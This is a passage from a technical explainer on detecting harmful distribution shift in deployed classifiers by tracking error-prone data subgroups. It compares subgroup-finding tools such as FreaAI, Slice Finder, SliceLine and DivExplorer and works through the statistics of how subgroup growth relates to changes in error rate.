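# Detecting harmful distribution shift by comparing error-prone subgroups in a reference dataset and a new one

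## What is being compared, and why

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applicants into those who will repay and those who will not, or mammograms into those that show a tumor and those that do not. Its developers train it on examples, then measure its accuracy on other examples for which they know the right answer. Once the classifier is in use, its inputs change, and the measured accuracy becomes less reliable. Statistical methods for noticing such changes are called drift detection. *Machine Learning Model Drift Detection Via Weak Data Slices* (Ackerman, Dube and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that finds the kinds of input on which the classifier already errs most, then tests whether they make up a different share of new data.

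Hospitals now face this problem acutely. In *Sharp focus*, Harvey (2026) warns that a medical model that tested well at one hospital may do worse at another, where patients and data systems differ, and that the decline "can go unnoticed for months". Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reported that Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a US nonprofit, had urged buyers of devices that use such models to decide how they will spot failures and who may take a device out of service.

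The most direct way to check accuracy on the new inputs is to collect the right answers and compute it again, but often nobody can do that in time. Ackerman, Barash and colleagues (2022) give typical cases in *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems*. An expert has to examine a mammogram or a hardware test log to label it. In a clinical trial, whether the patient survives may be easy to record, but it is known only long after the patient's data is collected. So someone has to decide from the new inputs alone whether the old accuracy figure still holds.

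### Two datasets and one rule

The reference dataset, D1, has N1 records. Each record consists of input features (age, occupation, weekly hours) and a target value, which is the correct answer the classifier tries to predict. Because the analyst has the target values, she knows which records in D1 the classifier got wrong. Their share of all records in D1 is the error rate, which the 2021 paper calls the misclassification rate, or MCR. The new dataset, D2, has N2 records with the same features and usually no target values. It may come from a later month, another hospital or another region.

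A subgroup is the set of all records that satisfy a rule on the input features. For example, if a classifier predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, one subgroup is everyone aged 33 to 64 who works more than 40 hours a week. The rule uses only input features, so anyone can apply it to D2 without knowing what the people in D2 earn.

As an invented example, suppose D1 holds 10,000 people and the classifier gets 1,500 of them wrong, an error rate of 15%. Suppose also that 2,000 of the 10,000 satisfy the rule, and the classifier gets 500 of those 2,000 wrong. The subgroup's share of D1, written π, is then 20%, and its error rate is 25%.

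That makes it a weak subgroup (a "weak data slice" in the 2021 paper), meaning that its error rate in the reference dataset is significantly above the overall error rate. The definition requires a significant difference because small subgroups can have high error rates by chance. For example, two mistakes in a subgroup of four people give an error rate of 50%, which could easily be bad luck. An algorithm usually searches D1 for weak subgroups, but rules written by a human expert work equally well for the comparison. Subgroups may overlap, so one person can belong to several.

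### Input shift and concept shift

Write x for the inputs and y for the target value. Their joint distribution, meaning how often each combination of inputs and answer occurs, splits into two factors:

p(y, x) = p(y | x) · p(x)

Here p(x) describes how often different inputs occur, and p(y | x) describes how likely each answer is for a given input. If the joint distribution has changed between D1 and D2, then p(x), p(y | x) or both have changed.

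Input shift, which many papers call covariate shift, is a change in p(x) alone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images differ in contrast and brightness, but what counts as a pedestrian does not change.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x). In the 2022 book, Ackerman and colleagues give the example of student loans, where the target value is the bank's decision. If the bank tightens its policy, it rejects a young applicant with a low credit rating whom it would have approved before. The applicant's features are the same, but the correct prediction has changed from approval to rejection.

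Input shift and concept shift are harder to separate in practice than in the formula. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) classifies rising wages as input shift, because an old model that rates borrowers by income slowly fails as incomes grow. But if borrowers at a given salary are now less creditworthy than before, p(y | x) has changed too, and the example looks at least partly like concept shift. Someone who has only the inputs of D2 can compare only p(x), and so cannot detect pure concept shift.

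### What a hypothesis test does

Suppose 1,050 of 5,000 people in D2 satisfy the rule, which raises the subgroup's share from 20% to 21%. Two random samples from the same population almost never agree exactly, so this difference proves little by itself. A hypothesis test compares the difference with what chance would produce.

The test starts from the null hypothesis that the subgroup makes up the same share of the populations behind D1 and D2. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a difference at least as large as the one in the data. For a rise from 20% to 21% in samples of these sizes, it is about 0.08, which is weak evidence of a change. If 1,300 of the 5,000 people (26%) had satisfied the rule, the p-value would be practically zero.

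The analyst chooses a threshold α beforehand, commonly 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. For a single test, α sets the false alarm rate, which is the probability of detecting a change when there is none. Power is the probability of detecting a change of a given size when there is one. It depends heavily on the amount of data, so failing to reject the null hypothesis on a small dataset is very weak evidence that nothing has changed. For example, if the true share has risen from 20% to 22%, a test for growth at α = 0.05 detects the increase about 88% of the time with 5,000 new records, but only about 30% of the time with 500.

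People misread p-values in two ways. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true, because the calculation assumes that it is true. A tiny p-value also does not mean that the change is large. With a million records in each dataset, a rise from 20.0% to 20.2% is highly statistically significant, but hardly anyone would act on it. Ackerman and colleagues raise both points against their own method and name measures of effect size, which express how large a difference is in practical terms, as future work.

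### Why "the data changed" is not enough

Two-sample tests are general tools for checking whether two samples come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one numeric feature at a time. For each value z, it computes the fraction of records at or below z in each dataset, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two fractions. With many features, the test is run on each one and the results are corrected for the number of tests. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. It measures how similar pairs of records are, both within each dataset and across the two. Lower similarity across the datasets than within them indicates that the distributions differ.

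Both tools test whether p(x) has changed at all. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many versions of them on image data and observed that in practice distributions shift constantly, often harmlessly. In one experiment, the reference images showed objects from angles between 0 and 175 degrees, and the new images showed them from the other side. The tests detected a clear shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. The tests even detected a shift in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test parts supposedly come from a random split. The sixes in the training part lean slightly to the right. The p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the effect on the classifier was negligible.

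A shift can also improve a classifier's accuracy. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) gave a pretrained classifier census records of men as its reference data and records of women as the new data. Its accuracy at predicting high income rose from 82.0% to 91.4%, which is consistent with high incomes being less common among the women, making "low income" a safer guess. The detectors based on Kolmogorov–Smirnov and MMD still raised an alarm almost every time.

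Nguyen and colleagues also prove a short identity that explains the mismatch. Let ℓ be 1 for a record the classifier gets wrong and 0 for a record it gets right, and let r be the factor by which that kind of record, inputs and target value together, has become more or less common in the new data. Then

new error rate − old error rate = average of (r − 1) · ℓ over the reference distribution.

Correctly classified records contribute zero to the change in error rate, so only the re-weighting of misclassified records matters. A general two-sample test responds to re-weighting of any records. Since a decent classifier is right about most records, most of what such a test can detect has no direct bearing on the error rate.

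General tests can also miss harmful shifts. *Failing Loudly* included adversarial shifts, in which someone alters images slightly to fool the classifier. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) reran a set of these experiments. With 1,000 new images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests caught none of the adversarial shifts and MMD caught 7%. The alterations barely change the distribution of any single pixel.

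An alarm about a harmless shift can still be useful. *MAGDiff* (2023) points out that a shift with little effect on accuracy can be a symptom of wrong assumptions or changed operating conditions. But a hospital that took a device offline at every detectable change would soon be unable to use it.

### The 2021 proposal and its two goals

Samuel Ackerman, Parijat Dube, Eitan Farchi, Orna Raz and Marcel Zalmanovici, all at IBM Research, presented their method at a workshop of ICSE 2021, a software engineering conference. IBM researchers already had an algorithm, FreaAI, that finds weak subgroups so that developers can diagnose a model. The new method reuses those subgroups to detect harmful distribution shift. Mistakes concentrate in them, so a change in their sizes should be more closely related to the error rate than a change elsewhere in the data. It is also easier to track the share of records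 that satisfy a rule, which is a single number, than to characterize a distribution over dozens of features.

Ackerman and colleagues give the method two goals. Both use the same null hypothesis for each subgroup, that its share is equal in the two populations (π2 − π1 = 0), but they differ in what counts as evidence against it.

The more modest goal is to detect changes in the inputs within error-prone regions. The test is two-sided, so growth and shrinkage both count (π2 − π1 ≠ 0). The paper treats such a change as worth investigating whether or not the error rate has changed.

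The more ambitious goal is to infer a likely rise in the error rate without any new target values. Here the test is one-sided and checks only for growth in a subgroup's share (π2 − π1 > 0). If the classifier now makes more mistakes, the regions where mistakes concentrate should have grown, so growth across many weak subgroups supports the inference that errors have increased. Because the test measures only shares, this inference also requires that the subgroups that were weak in D1 are still weak in D2. The 2022 book states this assumption in passing, as "assuming stability of the slice rules".

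### Sizes and error rates are separate comparisons

Showing that a weak subgroup has changed requires different data from showing that the classifier does worse in it, though the two claims are easy to confuse.

The subgroup contains 2,000 of the 10,000 people in the reference dataset and 1,300 of the 5,000 in D2. To compare these sizes, the analyst only has to apply the rule to D2, count the people it selects, and divide by the size of the whole dataset, which requires no new target values. Comparing error rates does require them. The reference subgroup has 500 mistakes out of 2,000, but the number of mistakes among the 1,300 is unknown until someone supplies target values for those people or for a sample of them.

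The subgroup's share of the data and the classifier's error rate inside it can change independently. The share could stay at 20% while the error rate rises from 25% to 40%, for example because pay for long hours has changed. Comparing sizes, the only comparison the 2021 method makes, would miss this. The share could also grow to 26% while the error rate inside the subgroup stays at 25%. Comparing those error rates would then show no change, although the overall error rate may well have risen because more people now fall where the classifier is weak.

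### The procedure in order

1. Run the trained classifier on the reference dataset D1 and mark each record as right or wrong.
2. Search D1 for weak subgroups. The result is a list of K rules on the input features.
3. For each rule, compute the subgroup's share of D1.
4. Apply the same K rules, unchanged, to the new dataset D2 and compute the shares there.
5. Test each subgroup for a difference between its two shares. Use the two-sided test to look for any change in the error-prone regions and the one-sided test to look for a likely rise in errors, and make that choice before looking at D2. This step yields K p-values.
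6. Combine the K p-values into a single decision, drift or no drift, with a correction that keeps the false alarm rate of the whole procedure at or below α.
7. If the decision is drift, have an expert label a sample of D2 and compare those labels with the classifier's predictions, or retrain the classifier.

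## Finding the subgroups where a classifier errs most

*FreaAI* (Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici, 2021) describes the algorithm that IBM uses to find weak subgroups. The algorithm takes the records of D1, their target values and the classifier's predictions, and needs no access to the classifier. The classifier should not have been trained on these records. Deep learning models often fit their training data almost perfectly, which leaves few mistakes to search (*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, 2025).

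### How FreaAI searches

FreaAI starts with single features, because a rule with one condition is the easiest to understand and act on. For a categorical feature, such as occupation, it computes the classifier's accuracy for each value. A numeric feature, such as age, has no ready-made groups, so the algorithm has to find ranges in which the classifier does badly.

One way, used by FreaAI, is to start with the shortest interval that contains a given share of the records, such as 90%, and shrink it. Statisticians call this a highest-density interval because the records are most crowded there. FreaAI narrows the interval, typically by 5% of the records at a time, and recomputes the accuracy. If accuracy falls, the narrower range is a candidate. If accuracy rises, the classifier must have done worse in at least one of the two strips just removed, so FreaAI checks those.

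The paper illustrates one such step with a classifier that identifies a frog's family from recordings of its calls. For one sound feature, the 90% interval is −0.077 to 0.273, and accuracy inside it is 98.40%. Narrowing this to the 85% interval, −0.046 to 0.269, raises accuracy to 98.58%, so FreaAI examines the excluded records, which lie between −0.077 and −0.046 and between 0.269 and 0.273. Later it removes the densest range and repeats the process on the remaining records until too few are left (for example, 10%).

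FreaAI uses decision trees to combine features. A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions, such as "is the person older than 32?", that sorts records into smaller and smaller branches. For every set of one, two or three features, FreaAI fits a tree that predicts whether the classifier was right or wrong on each record. The Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records, has 13 features, which makes 377 trees (13 for single features, 78 for pairs and 286 for triples). FreaAI keeps the branches where the classifier's mistakes are concentrated enough, regardless of how well each tree predicts. The answers that lead to such a branch form the subgroup's rule.

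FreaAI can also repeat the single-feature search inside a subgroup it has already found. Its developers tried clustering too, which groups similar records without using rules. Clustering found groups with low accuracy, but the developers had trouble automatically identifying which features distinguished a group from the rest.

### The size limit and the hypergeometric filter

Each candidate must then pass three checks. Its accuracy must be clearly below the overall accuracy (by default, 4% below the lower end of the confidence interval). It must also meet a minimum size, which the paper's text sets at two records or 0.5% of the number of misclassified records, whichever is larger. The minimums in the paper's results tables match 5% instead. For example, the minimum for Adult is 108 records, about 5% of the classifier's 2,178 mistakes.

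The last check is a significance test based on the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. Ackerman and colleagues illustrate it on a German credit dataset with 300 records, of which the classifier gets 230 right (76.7%). One subgroup, defined by a value of the credit history feature, has 21 records, and the classifier gets 14 of them right (66.7%). A random draw of 21 records would contain about 16 correct ones on average. The p-value is the probability that such a draw contains 14 or fewer:

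p = Σ C(230, x) · C(70, 21 − x) / C(300, 21), summed over x = 0, 1, …, 14

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b records out of a. The sum is about 0.19, which means that nearly one random draw in five would have at least this many errors, so FreaAI rejects the subgroup. The subgroup would need 12 or fewer correctly classified records to pass at the 0.05 level.

Larger subgroups pass the significance test more easily at the same accuracy. The paper reports a p-value of about 0.04 for a subgroup twice the original size, with 28 correct out of 42, and counts it as significant. But 0.04 is the probability of exactly 28 correct records. The paper's definition also includes the probabilities of all smaller numbers, which brings the p-value to about 0.08, so the doubled subgroup narrowly fails. At three times the original size, with 42 correct out of 63, the p-value is about 0.03 and the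 subgroup passes.

This preference for size suits drift detection, since a subgroup of a few dozen records has little effect on the overall error rate. It also means that FreaAI can report very large subgroups. Some of its results on the 14,653 records of Adult, with shares and error counts worked out from the published sizes and accuracies, are:

| Subgroup | Records | Share of dataset | Error rate | Share of all errors |
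|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 14,653 | 100% | 14.9% | 100% |
| Age 33–64 | 8,538 | 58% | 20.3% | 80% |
| Age 33–64 and 41–99 hours a week | 3,019 | 21% | 25.1% | 35% |
| Capital gain 3,942–4,934 | 122 | 0.8% | 31.2% | 2% |

The age subgroup contains more than half the dataset. Its error rate is only about five points above average, but its p-value is around 10⁻¹¹³. The classifier errs on about 7% of people outside this subgroup. The subgroup in the third row is nested inside the one in the second, so if more people aged 33 to 64 with long working hours appear in D2, both will tend to grow, and the analyst can count a single change twice.

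### Subgroups that are weak only by chance

Suppose a search examines 1,000 subgroups of 50 people each, and the classifier's true error rate is 15% in every one. By chance, about 30 of the subgroups will contain 13 or more mistakes. Each of those has an observed error rate of at least 26%, which is significantly above 15% at the 0.05 level. An analyst who saw only those 30 would wrongly conclude that the classifier is less accurate on them.

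FreaAI is vulnerable to this problem. Across seven prediction tasks, its decision trees produced 8,138 candidate subgroups, and 5,775 of them passed the hypergeometric filter at 0.05. If the candidates had been arbitrary groups with no real weakness, up to about 400 would have passed by chance. More than that could have passed by chance in practice, because the trees select only groups where the classifier already appears weak. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that they do not correct for the number of tests and call the p-value an "initial sanity check".

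In the frog dataset, the classifier that predicts the frog's family made only about 40 mistakes on 2,159 recordings, yet the trees produced 1,378 weak subgroups. Most of these must be different descriptions of the same few mistakes. A rule that fits a few misclassified calls may describe a kind of call that is hard to classify, or it may just describe those recordings.

Subgroups whose observed error rate is high only by chance make drift detection worse. The classifier's true error rate in such a subgroup is ordinary, so growth in the subgroup's share gives no reason to expect more mistakes, but it can still cause an alarm. Each such subgroup also adds a test, and correcting for the extra test makes real changes in the other subgroups harder to detect.

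### Keeping part of the reference data back

The remedy is to hold out a random part of the reference dataset D1 before the search. The analyst runs the finder on the rest and finalizes the subgroup rules. She then applies the rules to the held-out part, which did not influence them, and measures each subgroup's share and error rate there. She drops subgroups whose error rate is no longer clearly above average.

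Held-out records matter for the shares as well as the error rates. The shortest interval that contains 90% of one sample tends to contain slightly less than 90% of another from the same population, because the search fitted the interval's ends to the first sample. If the analyst takes the old share from the records used in the search, she may find a small difference in D2 even if the population hasn't changed. The 2021 drift method takes its shares from those records. Held-out records avoid this problem because neither dataset in the comparison has then influenced the rules.

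In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) show how much a difference in error rate can change on held-out data. They looked for properties of questions that go with a language model's wrong answers. In one analysis, they screened 34 properties of questions from LongBench v2, a benchmark about long documents. In the first part of the data, questions with a high density of entity phrases had an error rate 36 percentage points lower than the rest. The p-value was 0.008 for this property alone and 0.28 after a correction for all 34. In the held-out part, the difference was 5 percentage points.

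Real patterns can also shrink on held-out data. Repantis and colleagues built 160 questions about linked tables, half of which needed three lookups instead of one. The model did much worse on the three-lookup questions, as intended, but the gap was 67 points in the first part of the data and 48 in the held-out part. An error rate measured on the data used to select a subgroup therefore tends to be too high, even if the subgroup really is weak.

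A held-out sample does not remove every false finding. When the same researchers shuffled the errors so that no pattern could be real, their first screen still selected something in 23% of runs with the LongBench v2 data. Requiring a gap of at least ten points in the held-out part cut the rate to 8.5%. Also applying a standard correction for multiple testing lowered it to 1.4%.

Real gaps are hard to confirm with little data. In simulations with 115 to 160 examples in total, the procedure confirmed a true gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The rate reached 80% only for gaps of about 36 points or more. A hospital with a few hundred labeled images will therefore miss many real subgroups if it requires confirmation, while a bank with a million loans will miss almost none.

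### Other finders

Slice Finder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, developed mainly at Google, is older than FreaAI. It looks at the classifier's loss, a penalty that is largest for confident mistakes, and compares the loss inside a subgroup S with the loss in the rest of the data, S′. A subgroup has to pass a significance test, and the difference also has to be large compared with the spread of the losses:

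effect size = √2 · (average loss in S − average loss in S′) / √(variance in S + variance in S′)

Slice Finder's main search starts with all one-condition rules, then adds conditions one at a time. It does not lengthen a rule that already qualifies, and it stops after finding a set number of subgroups. This favors short rules and large subgroups. On about 30,000 census records, the first result was people married to a civilian spouse, with 14,065 records. The next two were husbands (12,463) and wives (1,406), most of whom were already in the first subgroup.

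Unlike FreaAI, Slice Finder corrects for running many tests. Chung and colleagues note that eight independent tests at the 0.05 significance level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false positive. They use α-investing, which starts the search with an allowance for false positives, uses some of it on each test and adds to it after each discovery. This limits the expected number of false discoveries relative to all discoveries.

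Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, took a different approach. Their tool scores each subgroup by a formula that rewards a high error rate and penalizes small size:

score = w · (error rate in subgroup / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − w) · (records in dataset / records in subgroup − 1)

The user chooses the weight w, between 0 and 1. With w = 0.95, the value in most of their experiments, the Adult subgroup aged 33 to 64 scores about 0.31. The nested subgroup with long working hours scores about 0.46 and ranks higher. The small capital gains subgroup scores about −4.9, so SliceLine leaves it out, because it reports only positive scores. With w = 0.5, all three scores would be negative. The ranking therefore depends heavily on w, which has no obviously correct value.

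SliceLine is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring subgroups among all combinations of the feature values. It doesn't have to check every combination, because extending a rule can never make it select more records or contain more total error. These limits cap the score of any extension, and if the cap is too low, the search skips all of the rule's extensions. The guarantee applies only to the ranking on D1, and SliceLine runs no significance test. Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false discoveries unlikely because users see only a few, usually large, subgroups and inspect them by hand. That seems too optimistic, because although a minimum size makes error rates less noisy, the top few results of a huge search are the ones most likely to be inflated by chance.

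*Looking for Trouble*, by Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, presents DivExplorer, which has the strongest guarantee of completeness. The user sets a minimum subgroup size, such as 5% of the data, and the tool lists every subgroup above it, with the difference between the subgroup's error rate and the overall one. It can also track false positives and false negatives separately, which is useful if one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

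An artificial dataset from the same paper shows why a complete list can matter. Each record has ten random yes/no features, and the classifier errs only when the first three agree, in which case it is wrong half the time. The overall error rate is therefore 12.5%. The rate is also 12.5% among records with "yes" for the first feature, so that feature alone doesn't reveal the problem. With "yes" for the first two, the rate is 25%, and with "yes" for all three, it is 50%. A tool that stops at the pair, as Slice Finder may, never reports the triple. A decision tree can do worse, because splitting first on any one of the three features leaves the error rate at 12.5% in both branches.

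But a complete list also includes every sufficiently large subgroup that is weak by chance. Pastor and colleagues give a significance measure for each subgroup. They also shorten the list by removing a rule if dropping one of its conditions barely changes the difference in error rates. They do not present this as a correction for the number of subgroups, so the held-out sample is as necessary here as with FreaAI.

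The exhaustive searches in all three tools need numeric features to be divided into bins, such as ages 30 to 39. FreaAI sets its own ranges, so it can find a group such as ages 33 to 64 without anyone specifying it, but this flexibility also makes it easier to fit noise.

People can write rules that define the subgroups instead of searching for them. In the drift paper, Ackerman and colleagues give the example of requiring acceptable accuracy for people aged 5 to 18 in certain regions. If an expert writes ten rules before seeing any errors, the correction for multiple testing covers only ten tests, and selection doesn't bias the error rates. But the expert has to think of the right groups. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), researchers added two artifacts to medical images, treating one as known and the other as hidden. Grouping the images by the known artifact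 missed much larger accuracy gaps caused by the hidden one. An automatic search with no information about either artifact found those gaps.

### Images and text

A rule such as "pixel 4,017 is brighter than 0.6" doesn't describe a meaningful group of mammograms. Rules can instead use metadata, the information recorded alongside each image. For the 568 mammography images in the drift paper, this included the patient's race and religion, earlier tests and biopsies, the imaging machine, and the size and location of lumps. The classifier saw only the images. Half of the images yielded 29 weak subgroups on average, each defined by a rule on a single feature. About 80% of the metadata features appeared in no rule, so a change confined to those features could go unnoticed.

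Metadata also has to be available for the new images. Each file already includes the machine's model number, but measuring a lump probably requires a radiologist to look at the image, and by then she could almost provide the target value as well.

If there is no useful metadata, the analyst can use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for an image or text, with similar items getting similar lists. *BehaviorBox* (2025) describes GEORGE, Spotlight and Domino as tools that use such representations to find clusters of similar items on which a model does badly, mostly in image classification. To measure a cluster's share in D2, the analyst has to run the same network on the new images and assign each one to a cluster by its embedding alone, because the target values are not available in D2. A new version of the network would change the embeddings, which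 could change the shares even if the images stayed the same.

Clusters are harder to interpret than rules. If cluster 7 has grown from 4% to 9%, someone still has to look at the images and work out what they have in common.

### How reliably the tools recover true subgroups

Nobody knows all the true weak subgroups in real data, so researchers usually test search methods on subgroups they have planted. Chung and colleagues picked random subgroups and flipped each record's target value with 50% probability, then checked how many of the affected records each method recovered and how many others it included. On artificial data, Slice Finder's step-by-step search did best, ahead of its decision-tree version, which cannot report overlapping subgroups, and well ahead of clustering. All the planted subgroups were defined by simple rules of the form the search looks for, so the result is weak evidence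 of how well it finds weaknesses that don't follow such rules.

Recent evaluations of image tools use narrower measures. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which compares a new tool with Domino, GEORGE, HiBug2 and Spotlight, uses precision at 10. For each discovered subgroup, it takes the ten images most likely to belong to that subgroup and counts how many belong to a given true subgroup. It then matches each true subgroup with the discovered one that fits it best and averages the results. Fewer evaluations use recall, the fraction of a true subgroup that a tool finds. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), this is because a tool may split one true subgroup in two or merge two into one, and recall then depends on how the evaluator matches discovered subgroups to true ones.

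Precision at 10 is a poor measure for drift detection because it scores only ten images in a subgroup, while the drift test counts all of them. A tool can get a perfect score even if the other 500 images in the subgroup are unrelated. Extra subgroups with no real weakness also do not lower the score, because only the best match counts. *CB-SLICE* adds a measure of how much of the whole matched subgroup comes from the true one, which is more relevant to the drift test.

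In the medical imaging study, the automatically discovered subgroups reproduced the performance gaps from the hidden artifact, but one of them matched no planted group in either accuracy or membership. The study attributes this mismatch to other, unknown factors in the original images that affect accuracy, which is plausible but hard to verify.

Repantis and colleagues also ran SliceLine on their language-model data. On LongBench v2, where the model got 51% of the questions wrong, SliceLine found groups with error rates of 85% to 93%. None of the 41 properties in their main analysis passed even the first screen. They did not test SliceLine's groups on held-out questions, so the groups may be real, but with so few examples, a 93% error rate found by searching is poor evidence of a weak subgroup.

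### Choices for a practitioner

Every tool needs a minimum subgroup size. SliceLine's default is 32 records or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. *AutoSlicer* (2022), another finder, also uses the minimum to speed up its search, since adding conditions to a rule cannot make a subgroup larger. A better way to choose the minimum is to calculate how many held-out records are needed to confirm that a subgroup's error rate is above the overall rate. If the overall rate is 15% and the subgroup's true rate is 25%, about 90 held-out records from the subgroup give an 80% chance of confirming the difference with a one-sided test at 0.05. If the true rate is 20%, it takes about 340. For a subgroup that makes up 5% of the data, the full held-out sample would need roughly 1,800 records in the first case and 6,800 in the second.

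Two features per rule are usually enough. In the drift experiments, FreaAI searched for rules with up to three features on Adult and on the frog recordings, but no three-feature rules passed the hypergeometric filter. About 90% or more of the rules that passed used two. A third feature multiplies the number of candidate subgroups and leaves fewer records in each, so it makes sense mainly when D1 is very large or an expert has reason to suspect a specific combination.

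The analyst should keep far fewer subgroups than a finder returns. The drift experiments used 187 on average for Adult and 771 for the frogs, although half of the frog data contains only about 20 mistakes. Together these subgroups covered over 90% of the misclassified records, but coverage alone is a weak measure, since a rule that selected every record would cover 100%. A sensible approach is to drop any rule whose error rate is nearly the same as a shorter rule's, confirm the rest on the held-out sample, and keep perhaps ten or twenty that cover different mistakes. The analyst should settle the list before she looks at D2, because changing the rules after seeing which subgroups have grown would bring back the selection by chance that the held-out sample was meant to prevent.

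## What a growing weak subgroup implies for the error rate

Once the list of weak subgroups is final, the analyst applies the rules to D2 and may find that one subgroup has grown by half. Ackerman and colleagues treat such growth as evidence that the classifier now makes more mistakes. Whether that inference is correct, and how many more mistakes to expect, depends on what else has changed between the two datasets.

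### The error rate as a weighted average

A subgroup S divides a dataset into the records inside it and the rest. If S has a share π of the records, and the classifier's error rate is e_S inside S and e_R in the rest, then

overall error rate = π · e_S + (1 − π) · e_R

This example uses a reference dataset with an overall error rate of 14.9%, the figure for Adult, and an invented subgroup with 10% of the records and an error rate of 35%. Out of every 1,000 records, the classifier gets 149 wrong, of which 35 are among the 100 records in the subgroup and 114 are among the other 900. The error rate outside the subgroup is therefore 12.7%.

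Suppose the subgroup's share is 15% in D2 and both error rates stay the same. The overall error rate then changes by

Δπ · (e_S − e_R)

where Δπ is the change in the share. This comes to 0.05 × (0.350 − 0.127), or 1.1 percentage points, so the overall error rate rises to 16.0%. That is a small effect for a subgroup that has grown by half and in which the classifier errs almost three times as often as elsewhere. Small subgroups matter even less. If the Adult subgroup with capital gains between 3,942 and 4,934 doubled in size, the overall error rate would rise by about 0.14 points.

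The error rates themselves can also change. Writing π₂ for the new share and Δe for a change in an error rate, the full account is

new error rate − old error rate = Δπ · (e_S − e_R) + π₂ · Δe_S + (1 − π₂) · Δe_R

Without target values in D2, the analyst can calculate only the first term. The other two can easily outweigh it. In the running example, the overall error rate would stay at 14.9% if the rate inside the subgroup fell from 35% to 27.6%, or if the rate outside fell from 12.7% to 11.4%. The second change is smaller because 85% of the records are outside the subgroup.

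*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) develops this kind of accounting for any grouping of the records, given some target values from the new data. In its main example, a model that predicts whether people have jobs is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data comes from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Accuracy may be lower in Maryland because it has more people of a familiar but difficult kind, because the same kind of person has different job prospects there, or because it has kinds of people the model has hardly seen. To separate these causes, Cai and colleagues compare error rates only over the kinds of people who are common in both states. A subgroup rule lacks this safeguard, because new members can satisfy the rule and still be unlike any of the old ones.

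### When the error rates stay fixed

Input shift alone does not guarantee the estimate of 16.0%. It keeps the error rate fixed for each combination of inputs, but a subgroup contains many combinations, and their proportions can change. Suppose the two halves of the example subgroup have error rates of 5% and 65%, and all of the growth is in the first half. The error rate inside the subgroup then falls to 25%, and the overall rate falls to 14.5%. So even under pure input shift, a weak subgroup can grow by half while the classifier becomes slightly more accurate.

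How likely a growing weak subgroup is to raise the error rate depends on how uniform the subgroup is. In the Adult dataset, the classifier's error rate is 25.1% for people aged 33 to 64 who work more than 40 hours a week and about 17.7% for the others in that age range. Both rates are above the overall rate, so growth in either part would still add mistakes. A subgroup finder that reports only short rules can hide larger differences within a subgroup than this.

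Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, provide some evidence on whether a weak subgroup's error rate stays stable. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each record, flag the records above a threshold, and track the share of flagged records over time. The flagged records are similar to a weak subgroup, but no readable rule defines them. In tests on four tabular datasets, the researchers withheld many records of one kind from training and gradually added them back in the simulated new data. They had set the threshold so that at most 20% of flagged records in the reference data had a low error. In the new data, this share was almost always below 25% but sometimes reached 40%.

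The makeup of the flagged group was therefore fairly stable. But all the records in each test came from one dataset, so there was no reason to expect the relation between inputs and target values to change. The result supports the assumption of fixed error rates under the conditions where that assumption is already most plausible.

### When the mix of errors stays fixed

Ackerman and colleagues argue that more mistakes should make weak subgroups grow. Their argument fits a different assumption, that misclassified records become more common but the mix of inputs within the misclassified records and within the correctly classified records stays the same.

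In the running example, 35 of the 149 misclassified records are in the subgroup, so P(S | error) is about 0.235. Of the 851 correctly classified records, 65 are in the subgroup, so P(S | correct) is about 0.076. If these two fractions stay fixed and m is the new overall error rate, then

new share = m · 0.235 + (1 − m) · 0.076

Setting the new share to 0.15 and solving for m gives

m = (0.15 − 0.076) / (0.235 − 0.076) ≈ 0.46

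The same growth that implied an error rate of 16.0% now implies one of about 46%.

| | D1 | D2 with fixed error rates | D2 with a fixed mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup share | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Error rate inside | 35% | 35% | 73% |
| Error rate outside | 12.7% | 12.7% | 42% |
| Overall error rate | 14.9% | 16.0% | 46% |
| Share of all mistakes that are inside | 23.5% | 32.8% | 23.5% |

The two predicted increases differ by a factor of 28. In general the factor is 1/r², where r is the correlation between being in the subgroup and being misclassified, with each coded as 0 or 1. Here r is about 0.19. The two assumptions would give the same increase only if the subgroup contained every misclassified case and no correctly classified ones.

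A fixed mix is a strong assumption, because it means the odds of a mistake grow by the same factor, about five in this example, for every kind of record. Where the inputs don't fully determine the correct answer, this can happen only if the relation between inputs and target values has changed, which is concept shift. The 2021 experiments satisfy the assumption by design, because they raise the error rate by resampling misclassified records more often.

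The estimate is also very sensitive to sampling noise. A one-point change in the subgroup's share changes the estimated overall error rate by 6.3 points. With 5,000 new records, a share of 10% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. If nothing had changed but an analyst happened to observe 10.5%, they would calculate an error rate of 18%. Under fixed error rates, the same random difference would move the estimate by only 0.1 points.

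### The same equation in label-shift estimation

Statisticians know the second calculation from a different problem. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. One week in January, the program reports pneumonia in 5% of patients, and the hospital wants to know the true rate.

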